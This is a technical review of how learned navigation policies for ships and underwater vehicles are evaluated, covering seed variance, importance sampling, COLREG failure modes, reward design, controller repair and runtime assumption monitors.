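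The average over seeds describes a training method, but a vessel carries only one of the networks that method can produce. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary method's average is about 74 to 83%. For a single new policy trained the same way, the corresponding range is about 63 to 93%, assuming that compliance rates are normally distributed across seeds. A published average is therefore a poor substitute for testing the network that will go on board. The same applies after retraining, even if the developer changes only the seed.

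Müller and colleagues handle this correctly in their statistical tests by treating each seed's mean score as one observation, which gives ten observations per method instead of 10,000. Even so, the counterexample-trained policies scored higher when engaged than the ordinary ones, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.001).

Research on other learned policies suggests that ten seeds is a reasonable number but not a large one. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of network on simulated grid puzzles, testing each policy three more times only reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a five-point difference from 43 to 36. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning on simulated robots, found that three seeds were not enough to show which training method was better. The average width of its confidence intervals fell from about 90% with two seeds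 to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three had happened to give similar results.

### Why search results are not a failure rate

The ordinary policies broke a rule in 4.3% of random runs and 42.4% of adversarial ones. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the researchers chose the encounters, so neither figure alone measures how often the policies would break a rule at sea.

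The score also depends on the search method. Sitorus and colleagues tested the same hand-designed system against three kinds of adversarial agent, training each kind five times. The share of cases that ended in a collision ranged from 43% to 71% across all the training runs, and from 58% to 71% for one algorithm alone.

Estimating a failure rate requires a model of how often each kind of encounter occurs. Aviation has had such models for decades. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes models fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. A simulator draws encounters from the model and counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio, an internationally accepted measure of safety, is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the avoidance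 system divided by the probability without it. The main systems the review covers use hand-written rules or an optimised table, not a trained network, but the calculation would be the same for a learned policy. For ships, the model would have to come largely from AIS records, which have gaps for small craft.

Even with a good model, plain random sampling is slow when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a learned policy for the Go2 robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, it takes roughly 2,800 runs on average to find one failure and about 280,000 to collect 100.

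### Recovering a rate by importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator deliberately tests too many dangerous encounters and then corrects for it. Each run receives a weight:

w = probability of the encounter at sea / probability of the encounter in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search has found failures near the boundary between head-on and crossing encounters, and that 1% of encounters at sea fall in this region. The policy fails in 10% of them and never elsewhere, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. The evaluator draws half of 10,000 test encounters from the region and half from ordinary traffic. About 5,050 land in the region, and 505 of those fail. The raw failure rate is about 5%, roughly fifty times the true rate. To correct it, the evaluator weights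 each failure by 1/50.5, because an encounter in the region is 50.5 times as likely in the test as at sea. The weighted failures add up to 10, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

Plain sampling with 10,000 runs would produce about ten failures, and its estimate would typically be off by about a third, compared with about 4% for the weighted estimate. Plain sampling would need around 530,000 runs to match the weighted estimate's accuracy.

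Drawing half the tests from ordinary traffic is a safeguard. Without it, a failure in a rarely sampled situation could have an enormous weight, or the test could miss it altogether. If a share α of the tests comes from the dangerous region and the rest from ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 in the example. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) call such a blend a defensive mixture in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*.

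Clopper–Pearson bounds no longer apply, because a weighted run is not a simple pass or failure. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here N is the number of runs and W is the largest possible weight. Z and V are the mean and variance of the weighted outcomes, where a successful run counts as zero. In the example, the three terms at 95% confidence are 0.10%, 0.01% and 0.17%, which add up to a bound of 0.28%. Plain sampling with ten failures in 10,000 runs gives a tighter bound of 0.17%. The weighted bound becomes tighter only somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 runs. When runs are limited, importance sampling is much better for estimating the failure rate than for guaranteeing an upper limit on it.

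Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car-braking problem and a simulated quadrotor, neither of which used a learned policy. For the quadrotor, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%. The improvement was larger in the braking problem, where the failures occupied a small region near the edge of the possible starting conditions.

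An evaluator cannot simply attach weights to the failures a search has found, because earlier scores influenced which encounters the search tested next. It is safer to use those failures to locate the dangerous region, fix the sampling mixture, and then draw new encounters from it.

The method also works better when a test varies a few starting values than when it applies a long series of disturbances. If a test alters the target ship's steering at every step, the run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Over the 80 steps of one of Müller and colleagues' runs, a weight of 1.1 per step becomes about 2,000, and 0.9 per step becomes about 0.0002. One unusual run can then dominate the estimate. The weights will also be wrong if the model of traffic is wrong, however many runs there are.

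### The minimum a test report should contain

Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs, the starting conditions, the criteria for success and a description of the failures. They recommend writing the criteria before testing and giving competing policies the same starting conditions. In their tests, two learned policies for folding a shirt succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so testing them from different arrangements could have made either look far better than the other.

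A vessel's test report should also identify the exact network, the simulator and the version of the specification. It should list results from a search separately, with the number of simulations, the lowest score and the distinct kinds of failure. The table shows the minimum figures to report for tests on sampled encounters, with values for the ordinary policies on random encounters.

| Figure | Example |
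|---|---|
| Number of policies and seeds | 10 policies, one per seed |
| Source and number of encounters | Random two-vessel encounters, 10,000 per policy |
| Engagement, for each rule | 21.0% for the three give-way rules combined; separate figures needed |
| Compliance when engaged, with the number of engaged runs | 78.3% of about 2,100 runs per policy |
| Confidence interval or bound, and its type | About 74–83% for the average over seeds (95%, two-sided) |
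| Spread between seeds | Standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points |
| Arrivals, with the time limit | 75.1% within 20 minutes |
| Collisions or safety-zone contacts | Combined with late runs in the published results; separate figure needed |
| Distribution of scores | Mean of +10.9 s when engaged, with a cluster near −20 s |
| Main kinds of failure | No attempt to turn |

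## Unsafe behaviour that testing reveals in surface vessels

In a compliance rate, a ship that never turned counts the same as one that turned 18° instead of the required 20°. To repair a policy, a developer has to know which happened and whether the cause is the reward, the observation, the available actions or the training encounters. Seven kinds of failure are worth looking for in surface vessels, and each leaves different traces in the run log.

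| Failure | What to check in the log |
|---|---|
| Holding course for the goal | Largest change of heading and speed between the start of the encounter and the closest approach |
| Turning too late or too little | Time left before the predicted collision when the heading has changed by 10°; total change of heading |
| Turning the wrong way | Direction of the turn; whether the own ship crosses the target's track ahead of the target |
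| Leaving the stand-on role early, or keeping it too long | Changes of heading and speed while the stand-on duty applies; time of the first action once the other ship has failed to give way |
| Endangering another ship | Predicted closest approach to every other ship, just before and just after the manoeuvre |
| Stalling, circling or detouring | Time taken and distance sailed, compared with the distance gained towards the goal |
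| Failing in unfamiliar conditions | Any of the above, when one condition changes and the encounter stays the same |

### Holding course for the goal

In many of the failed runs in Müller and colleagues' tests, the policy attempted no manoeuvre. The imitation policies that Pham and colleagues trained often hit stationary ships. Across 7,600 episodes in one anchorage, one of these policies hit 1,837 anchored ships and 232 moving ones. It passed far more anchored ships than moving ones, but it also hit a higher proportion of those that came within a nautical mile (0.8%, compared with 0.5% of moving ships). Predicting where other ships will go is therefore not its main difficulty.

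Further training by reinforcement learning raised arrivals but barely changed the collision rate, and the reward probably explains part of this. A ship earns 200 points for arriving, loses 20 for each step in which its hull overlaps another's, and loses 50 for leaving the area. A collision does not end the episode, so a ship can hit another and still collect the 200 points. Rewards are discounted by 1% per ten-second step, so if the goal is near, arriving 11 steps later loses the ship about 21 points. A detour of less than two minutes can therefore lose it more points than a one-step collision.

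Offline reinforcement learning has a further difficulty because it trains on a fixed set of recorded voyages, without a simulator, and the recorded crews hardly ever collided. The data therefore contain almost no examples of the 20-point collision penalty. That leaves the penalty for passing close, which is at most one point per step until the hulls touch.

### Turning too late or too little

In the earlier crossing example, cargo ship A has to give way to cargo ship B. The table shows how far apart they would pass, in nautical miles, if A turned to starboard at different times. It treats the ships as points and the turn as instantaneous.

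| A's turn | 15 minutes before collision | 7 minutes before | 3 minutes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 60° | 2.1 | 0.99 | 0.42 |

With a 60° turn, each minute of delay reduces the clearance by about 260 metres. A small early turn can leave more room than a large late one, so an evaluator should log the time and the size of the turn separately.

Pham and colleagues' measurements suggest that imitation policies turn too gently. In three of the four anchorages, the policy's sharpest turn in an episode, measured as heading change per metre travelled, averaged between a fifth and a third of the human crews'. The true gap is probably smaller, because errors in AIS data and ships swinging at very low speed inflate the human figures. Hard turns are rare in the records, so a network that learns to reproduce typical actions has few examples of them to learn from. When the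 hand-written safety layer replaced some of the policy's actions, the sharpest turns became sharper and most of the collisions disappeared. This fits the explanation that the policy turned too gently, though the layer also slowed the ship.

The benchmark does not record when a turn began, so it provides no rate for late turns. The clearest example of lateness is the Trondheim ferry planner, a hand-designed system whose traffic updates were slow.

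### Turning the wrong way

Meyer and colleagues' policy crossed ahead of target ships that approached from more than 45° off the bow. Its reward makes this unsurprising. The penalty for a nearby ship depends on its distance, its velocity and its angle θ from the bow, through the factor

1 / (1 + e^|θ|)

with θ in radians. The factor is 0.50 for a ship dead ahead, 0.31 at 45° and 0.17 at 90°. A ship on the beam therefore counts about a third as much as one ahead, and the reward has no separate penalty for crossing a bow. Meyer and colleagues give no failure rate for these larger angles, only the observation that the behaviour changes there.

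Müller and colleagues' give-way formula would also miss some of these cases, because a ship can satisfy it and still pass ahead of the target. To detect them, the evaluator can add a predicate requiring the own ship to be behind the target, measured along the target's heading, when it crosses the target's track.

The available actions can also cause unsafe behaviour. Pham and colleagues' safety layer chooses among turns of 8°, 16° and 24° to either side, slowdowns, and moves towards the goal. If the policy's action would lead to a collision, the layer picks the safe alternative that makes the most progress. It does not favour starboard turns, so it may well turn to port in a head-on meeting. It also replans after at most four steps, when a 24° turn is only half complete, and the result could look like the series of small alterations that Rule 8 discourages. The benchmark counts only collisions,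 so it would record either manoeuvre as a success.

### Leaving the stand-on role early, or keeping it too long

Meyer and colleagues' policy departs from the stand-on role by design. When a target crossed from port, the policy manoeuvred to pass behind it, which the reward encourages. For a ship 100 metres away and approaching at one metre per second, the penalty is about 10% higher to port than at the same angle to starboard. Meyer and colleagues chose these weights because they assumed that every target was restricted in its ability to manoeuvre.

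This policy would fail a stand-on test against ordinary cargo ships, and a larger penalty for collisions would not help. The policy would need a reward for holding course and an observation that shows whether the other ship is restricted in its ability to manoeuvre.

Neither this policy nor those of Müller and colleagues had to hold course as the stand-on vessel, so their tests don't show whether they would do so for too long. The available stand-on scores come from hand-designed behaviour, such as the simulated ship that sailed a full circle.

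### Avoiding one ship by endangering another

*Aeolus Ocean* (Vekinis and Perantonis, 2023) describes a policy trained for a simulated eight-metre motorboat and lists the rules it should follow, including the part of Rule 8 that says a change of course should not "result in another close-quarters situation". Scoring each pair of ships separately can hide a breach of this rule. If a turn increases the distance to one ship from 300 to 900 metres but reduces the distance to another from 900 to 300, the encounter with the first ship looks like a success.

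An incomplete observation can cause this failure. Meyer and colleagues divide the surroundings into nine sectors and give the policy the velocity of only the closest moving ship in each. If a slow ship is closer than a fast one in the same sector, the policy receives no information about the fast ship's speed. An evaluator can place two ships in one sector, swap their speeds and see whether the policy's response changes.

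The clearest demonstration again comes from a hand-designed system. In the three-ship co-simulation, the own ship responded only to the target with the highest risk score. The evidence for learned policies is indirect. Collision rates rose when copies of a policy steered all the ships, but the counts do not show how often an attempt to avoid a third ship caused the collision.

### Stalling, circling and detouring

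A policy can avoid collisions by making no progress towards its goal, as an early comparison of learning algorithms shows. In *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms’ Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters*, Larsen, Teigen and colleagues (2021) trained policies with PPO and three alternatives, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy. The start and goal were eight kilometres apart, and the courses ranged from an empty straight line to a curved path among islands and moving ships. The researchers trained one policy per algorithm on each course and tested each policy over 100 episodes.

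PPO completed every course. The other three failed once the straight path had four fixed obstacles, and none of them averaged more than half the distance on the courses with obstacles. DDPG and SAC scored almost perfectly for avoiding collisions and staying on the path because they stopped in front of an obstacle and stayed there until the 10,000-second limit. On a curved path with moving ships, SAC instead strayed six kilometres from the path on average.

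The reward penalised waiting far less than colliding. A ship standing still on its path lost about 0.1 points per second, plus a penalty for nearby obstacles, while a ship that collided lost thousands. The episode also ended once the total fell below −2,000, so waiting could never lose as many points as colliding. But the policy trained with PPO got past the obstacles under the same reward, so the algorithm mattered too. With only one policy per combination, part of the difference may be chance.

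Similar behaviour appears in recent work on recorded ship traffic. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, used about two years of AIS tracks from the Singapore Strait to train policies offline. A policy earns 100 points for reaching its goal and incurs a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another ship. Their method, BCRL, gives the policy a budget δ for future costs. It favours actions whose lowest achievable future cost, as estimated by a network, fits within the budget. If the outcome of each action is certain, the budget after a step with cost c becomes

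δ′ = (δ − c) / γ

where γ is the discount factor. For uncertain outcomes, they use a modified update and prove that the average cost stays within the initial budget, provided that the cost estimates are exact. A trained network's estimates are not, and even an average within the budget allows some close encounters.

They tested BCRL and three earlier methods on the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with the surrounding ships replaying their recorded tracks.

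| | Runs with an approach within 555 m | Reached the goal | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 8.6 knots |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 7.1 knots |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 11.0 knots |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 16.5 knots |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 41.6 knots |

Methods with fewer close approaches reached the goal less often. CCAC looks safest by the first column, but it never reached the goal and travelled faster than any cargo ship can. BCRL's result is the most useful of the four, although its advantage over the captains is uncertain. With 300 test runs, a rate of 26% has a standard error of at least 2.5 percentage points, and some of the gain may come from the 12% of runs that never reached the goal. The cost also does not depend on which ship had to give way, so the study does not measure compliance with the COLREGs.

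### Failing in unfamiliar conditions

Meyer and colleagues' policy handled a narrow archipelago off the Norwegian coast when no other ships were there. When it met another ship in restricted water, it tended to get lost looking for another route to the goal. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the training encounters, in which the fixed obstacles were circles that the vessel could always sail around.

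Sensor noise and water currents reveal gaps in what the policy observes, as they did in Pham and colleagues' tests. The evaluator can replay the same encounters with increasing noise or current and report the level at which failures begin.

Unfamiliar ship sizes are harder to test with these simulators. Meyer and colleagues used a single model ship. In JaxNaviSim's basic motion model, a ship's length and beam affect what the policy observes and whether hulls touch, but not how quickly the ship turns or stops. A policy could therefore do equally well there on 100-metre and 300-metre ships without being tested on the difference in handling.

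### Telling a policy fault from other faults

A policy can violate a rule without making a mistake if the encounter made compliance impossible. The search over the own ship's manoeuvres described earlier can rule this out. Repeating the search from successive points in the run also reveals the last chance to comply, the latest point from which some manoeuvre satisfies the rule. If A has to pass B at half a nautical mile with a turn of at most 60°, its last chance comes about three and a half minutes before the collision. A policy that first turns three minutes before the collision has already made its mistake, so the evaluator should look at its earlier decisions.

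This works only if the set of manoeuvres is large. Pham and colleagues' safety layer considers 15 short sequences of actions, and they warn that a safe action may exist even if none of the 15 is safe.

The specification is probably at fault if the verdict changes under other reasonable thresholds, or if an experienced navigator would approve the track. Missing information can also make the verdict unreliable. When Meyer and colleagues' vessel turns for a ship crossing from port, the turn is right if that ship is restricted in its ability to manoeuvre and probably wrong otherwise, so the log has to record the ship's status. The simulator is probably at fault if the violation disappears with a shorter time step or a better motion model.

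Once the evaluator has ruled these out, a few more runs can narrow down the cause within the policy. If the failure disappears when the policy receives exact positions and velocities, the observation is at fault. If it remains, the evaluator can compute the return of a compliant manoeuvre from the same starting point, using the training reward and discount factor. If that return is lower than the failed run's, the reward is probably at fault. If it is higher, training did not find the better behaviour, which suggests too few encounters of that kind or an unsuitable algorithm. Before retraining, it is also worth checking that the policy could have ordered the manoeuvre, since a vessel with a fixed speed cannot slow down.

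### What repair does

Retraining on counterexamples suits failures caused by encounters missing from the training data. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, it roughly halved the violation rate when a give-way rule applied, but the vessel reached its destination much less often. Retraining may also make a policy too cautious, because a policy trained mostly on dangerous encounters may learn to turn for ships that would have passed safely. An evaluator can test for this by running encounters in which no rule applies, counting unnecessary manoeuvres and measuring the time they add.

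Changing the reward is more direct, but it can replace one failure with another. To stop their policies from stalling, Larsen and colleagues reduced the collision penalty to 1,000 points and deducted one point for every second a ship was stationary. Waiting could now incur a larger penalty than a collision. The three weaker algorithms did much better on the training courses, but they coped badly with simulations of the Trondheim Fjord, where PPO did better. Larsen and colleagues attribute the weaker algorithms' poor results there to compressing 180 distance readings into nine sectors, combined with the difference between the training and test environments.

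The new reward also dropped the penalty for being close to obstacles, so a near miss now carries no penalty in itself. DDPG used a discount factor γ of 0.98, which limits the total discounted penalty for waiting forever to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 points, still far less than the penalty for a collision. A developer who changes the penalties therefore has to check them together with γ.

A training method that improves results in some waters can worsen them in others. Pham and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, and tested them in traffic where all the ships could react. At both intersections and in the eastern lanes, the new policies arrived more often and collided slightly less often than the imitation policies. In the western lanes, collisions fell from 11.5% to 6.6% of runs, but arrivals fell from 94% to 43%, so collisions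 per 100 arrivals rose from about 12 to about 15.

Adding missing information to a policy's observations has fewer obvious side effects. In tests by Pham and colleagues, policies that could observe the water current stayed closer to the recorded tracks, although the tests used a single training seed and one day of traffic per area. Such a policy needs an onboard estimate of the current, and the evaluator has to test what happens when that estimate is wrong.

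## Specifying and testing underwater vehicles

Very little in the COLREGs can be tested on a submerged vehicle. Their encounter rules depend on vessels seeing each other, and a submerged vehicle can't see a ship's lights or show its own. The rules matter again when the vehicle surfaces as a small, low object that a ship may not notice. For the time it spends underwater, the operator usually writes the specification, which mostly concerns the seabed, nearby structures and the battery.

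Position is also much less certain. Without satellite signals, a vehicle often has to estimate its position by tracking its measured speed and heading over time, so small errors accumulate. A constant speed error of one centimetre per second puts the estimate 36 metres off after an hour. Communication mostly relies on sound, which carries a few thousand bits per second in good conditions and often far less. A person on shore therefore can't watch the camera feed and take over, as the operator in the cabin of the *Sim2Sea* boat could.

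### What operators ask for

Most of these requirements are simple to write in STL. The limits in the table are invented, except for the distance from the pipe.

| Requirement | Formula | What the vehicle needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a pipe | always (10 m < distance < 50 m) | Sonar range to the pipe |
| Depth | always (depth < 100 m) | Water pressure, which is easy to measure |
| Altitude | always (height above seabed > 2 m) | Sonar range to the seabed, including any rise ahead |
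| Keep-out zone | always (distance to zone > 20 m) | Its own position, which drifts |
| Energy to return | always (energy left > energy to get home + reserve) | The current on the way home |

The keep-out zone is the hardest of these to test accurately. With a position error of 36 metres, a vehicle that estimates it is 20 metres outside the zone may be 16 metres inside. A simulator has the true position, so the evaluator should score that rather than the vehicle's estimate. Currents cause a similar problem for the energy rule. A vehicle that moves through the water at 1 metre per second takes an hour to cover 3.6 kilometres in still water, but two hours against a current of half a metre per second.

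Developers sometimes include such limits only in the reward. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026), a simulated vehicle learns to reach a target at the surface and loses reward for entering a contaminated area on the way. As with the COLREGs, a penalty does not guarantee compliance, so the evaluator still needs a separate formula to check whether the vehicle avoids the area.

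A limit may also allow brief violations. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) describes pool trials of a learned surfacing controller in which a run failed if the robot left the work area for more than five seconds. In STL, this rule is roughly "always (eventually[0, 5 s] inside)", which permits any number of four-second excursions.

Operators also specify the order of a vehicle's tasks and when it should abort them. Aubard, Quijano and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, model such plans as behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and actions in a fixed hierarchy that software can verify. This verification covers the plan, but a learned controller that carries out one of its steps needs its own tests.

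### The pipeline problem

The best-studied underwater specification comes from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A vehicle follows a pipe on the seabed and scans it with a side-looking sonar, which works between 10 and 50 metres. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, receives the heading relative to the pipe and the distance to it, and outputs a turn. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, write the requirement as

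always[0, 30 s] (y > 10 and y < 50)

where y is the distance from the pipe. The robustness score is the smallest distance to either limit during the run. A vehicle that starts 12 metres from the pipe can't score above +2, however well it steers, so average scores are comparable only between controllers tested from the same starts.

The vehicle travels at a fixed 0.4855 metres per second, so it covers at most 14.6 metres in a 30-second test. If it starts between 24.6 and 35.4 metres from the pipe, it can't reach either limit whatever the controller does. Drawing starting distances evenly from the whole corridor would waste 27% of the runs on such starts. Interface-aware STL would not flag these runs as vacuous, because the formula has no "if". Extending the test beyond 41 seconds would fix this, because the vehicle could then reach a limit even from the middle of the corridor.

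Lu and colleagues avoid these starts by placing the vehicle 12 to 22 metres from the pipe, with a heading of 10° to 30°. Many of the starts are still easy. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses the same distances and similar headings, with the vehicle pointing towards the pipe. If Lu and colleagues also point the vehicle towards the pipe, a controller that never turned would pass from about 70% of their starts. At 20°, for example, the vehicle would get only five metres closer to the pipe in 30 seconds. A pass rate for this problem means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

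Lu and colleagues' vehicle takes measurements every second, travelling about half a metre between them, while Ruchkin and colleagues' controller acts every two seconds. An evaluator should therefore test a network at the interval it will use on the vehicle.

Both groups needed a simplified motion model. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) found the detailed simulator too slow to generate large amounts of data, so they fitted a simpler model to it and trained the controllers on that model. They compare controllers using risk measures calculated from the robustness scores. One such measure, conditional value-at-risk, can be set to average only the worst 5% of runs, so good runs don't offset a few bad ones.

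They then derive limits on how much worse the risk could be in the detailed simulator, based on how far the paths in the two simulators differ. With the pipeline score, for example, if matching paths always stay within two metres of each other, their scores can't differ by more than two metres. A run that scores +4.5 in the simple model would then also pass in the detailed one, but a run that scores +0.5 might not.

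### Repairing a controller without breaking what worked

Retraining to fix one failure can cause another elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by dividing the starting states into 2,000 regions, each covering 0.1 metres of distance and 1° of heading, and sorting them into three groups:

- In 141 regions, a verification program proved that every start passes. The repair has to protect these.
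- In 896 regions, at least one of 100 random starts failed. The repair tries to fix these.
- In the other 963, no sampled start failed but the program found no proof. The repair initially does neither.

In a failing region, the worst sampled start missed the limit by only 0.24 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Such similar misses may have a common cause, such as a controller that levels off slightly too close to the pipe. The number of failing regions looks high, since a vehicle that never turned would fail in only about 620 under the same assumption about headings. But that vehicle would miss the limit by up to five metres and then continue towards the pipe.

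The repair program changes the network's weights by simulated annealing, the method described earlier for searching encounters. It starts with the failing regions that have the highest average scores, since these should be easiest to fix. At each step it adds small random numbers to the weights and simulates the sampled starts again. It then computes

E = average score of the failing starts + λ × average of log(score) over the protected starts

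and tends to keep changes that raise E. The constant λ, here 1, sets the weight of protection. The logarithm falls steeply as a protected start approaches a violation, which steers the search away from such changes. A separate check rejects any change that makes a protected start fail. Once a region is fixed, it joins the protected group.

The program repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions, and all 141 proven regions kept their proofs. The number of proven regions rose to 173, and the worst sampled score in each region, averaged over all regions, rose from 1.49 to 4.51 metres. Without the protection, annealing also repaired 730 regions, but nine of the 141 proven regions lost their proofs. Ordinary gradient ascent found no acceptable change.

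A region can lose its proof without containing a failure. Without protection, 166 regions still had a failing start after the repair, the same number that were left unrepaired, so sampling found no failures in the nine regions that lost their proofs. In this experiment, the protection preserved proofs but was not shown to prevent any failures.

The unproven regions are a bigger concern. Lu and colleagues also repaired a controller for a standard test problem in which a car must climb a hill. The protected repair fixed 123 of the 523 regions that had failed, but 410 regions failed afterwards, so ten failures were new. Since every proven region kept its proof, these must have come from the 11 regions that had passed sampling without a proof. No such region began to fail in the pipeline problem, but nearly half of all regions there had passed sampling without a proof. A developer could protect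 these regions too, but this might make the repair harder.

The program uses the same 100 starts per region throughout the repair, so the finished controller needs to be tested on new ones. Even if 100 new starts produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Proofs avoid this limit but are slow. Verification took an average of 233 seconds per region, or about 130 processor-hours for one pass over all 2,000 regions.

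### Predicting violations from monitored assumptions

A proof about the pipeline controller applies only while its assumptions hold, and a stuck fin can invalidate them in the middle of a mission. Ruchkin and colleagues built a monitor that estimates, during the run, how likely the assumptions are to hold. They used two:

- the vehicle's distance and heading are within the set for which verification succeeded;
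- the vehicle moves and measures as the model predicts, within stated error limits.

The monitor checks the position assumption by tracking many possible vehicle states, weighting them by how well they fit the measurements, and reporting the share of the weight inside the verified set. It checks the model assumption by testing whether any permitted setting of the model could explain the last four observations. The researchers calibrated both outputs on recorded runs, so that a confidence of 0.8 should mean that the assumption holds about 80% of the time. The simplest way to combine the two confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

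They tested the monitor on 194 runs in the detailed simulator. Each run had a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit the vehicle's turning. The monitor predicted once a second for the first 20 seconds whether the vehicle would stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

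| Monitor | Score for predicting safety |
|---|---|
| Position assumption alone | 0.80 |
| Model assumption alone | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.83 |
| Bayesian combination of both | 0.92 |

Multiplying the two confidences improved only slightly on the position monitor alone. The Bayesian method, which updates its estimate as the run continues, did much better, but it needs recorded runs in which both monitors operated together.

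When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed within the limits only 6% of the time, which suggests that monitoring them would raise few false alarms. The figure partly reflects the scenario, though. The vehicle was heading for the pipe and needed a sharp turn, so a stuck fin was far more dangerous than it would be on a straight stretch.

For safety, overconfidence is worse than excessive caution. In its worst range of confidence values, the product overstated the chance of safety by 18 percentage points on average. Squaring the product removed this overstatement but raised the average calibration error from 11 points to 24. An operator using the squared version would probably have to accept more aborted missions.

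The 3,880 predictions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would, because 20 come from each run and only about 64 runs would have had a stuck fin. Anyone repeating the experiment should put all the predictions from a run in either the calibration set or the test set.

### Extra weight and other changes to the vehicle

Operators often add or swap instruments between missions, which changes a vehicle's weight and balance. In *CORL-AUV*, Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects learned controllers on a real 26-kilogram vehicle. They trained policies with three models of water drag: a simple box approximation, coefficients measured as the real vehicle coasted to a stop, and a neural network that imitates detailed simulations of water flow.

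For the payload test, they trained one new policy with each drag model. During training they randomly varied the vehicle's volume and balance, by enough, they calculated, to cover an extra 0.907 kilograms. In simulation, the box policy lost nearly half its reward under this variation, while the water-flow and coasting-based policies kept theirs. The researchers then attached the weight to the stern and ran each policy five times in a tank, with three waypoints per run. The water-flow policy reached all 15 waypoints and the other two reached none, despite the coasting-based policy's success in simulation.

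Random variation in training evidently did not make up for a poor drag model. The coasting data came mainly from low speeds and left out how motion along one axis affects drag along another. Each policy's simulated reward came from the drag model it had trained on. Running the coasting-based policy in the water-flow simulator might have exposed the problem before the tank test.

The difference between five successful runs and none is too large to be chance, but only one policy was trained per drag model, so some of the difference could come from the training seed. Five successes in five runs are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. In a calm bay in the US Virgin Islands, without the added weight, the water-flow policy had a 19% lower median tracking error than the box policy over 15 segments. These trials measured how well the vehicle followed a path and did not test whether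 it stayed within a safety limit.

Simulation studies have tested larger changes. *EasyUUV* (2025) transferred a learned attitude controller to four simulated vehicles without retraining. The controller remained stable on all four but performed worse on one with twice the mass and five times the drag. *Learning to Dock* (Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues, 2025) studied docking with payloads outside the training range, including controllers that use a history of observations. Roche and colleagues' result is a reason to repeat such tests on hardware.

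Faults can change a vehicle's handling too. In the pool trials of the surfacing controller, the learned version succeeded in 24 of 28 runs and a baseline controller in 8 of 14. That difference is encouraging but could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). The real robot surfaced over a wider area than the simulated one, even though the simulation included random noise. A simulated test would therefore have underestimated how much clear water the robot needs.

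### Unfamiliar obstacles and uncertain positions

In *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Shafer and Gal (2026) trained a policy that turns camera and sonar images into thruster commands. One network chooses a nearby target point twice a second, and another controls the thrusters ten times a second. In a simulator with a cube, a cone and a cylinder on the seabed, the vehicle reached goals in its training areas in 59 of 60 runs. The table shows how often it reached goals in areas it had not visited in training.

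| Goal area | Clear water, perfect sensors | Sensor noise | Sensor noise and fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the cone | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 22 of 22 |
| Near the cube | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Near the cylinder | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Near the cylinder, the vehicle got stuck at a rounded end, which it had not encountered in training. Shafer and Gal suggest that noise and fog helped by occasionally knocking it free. That is plausible, but with 20 runs the improvement from two arrivals to eight is not statistically significant. The table also counts only arrivals, so it doesn't distinguish a vehicle that stopped safely from one that hit the cylinder.

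The noise test covers only one kind of position error. The policy trained with perfect position data, and the test added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres to the true position. Such errors largely cancel out over time, whereas dead-reckoning errors grow. An evaluator should also add a small constant error to the measured speed and let the position estimate drift for the length of a real mission.

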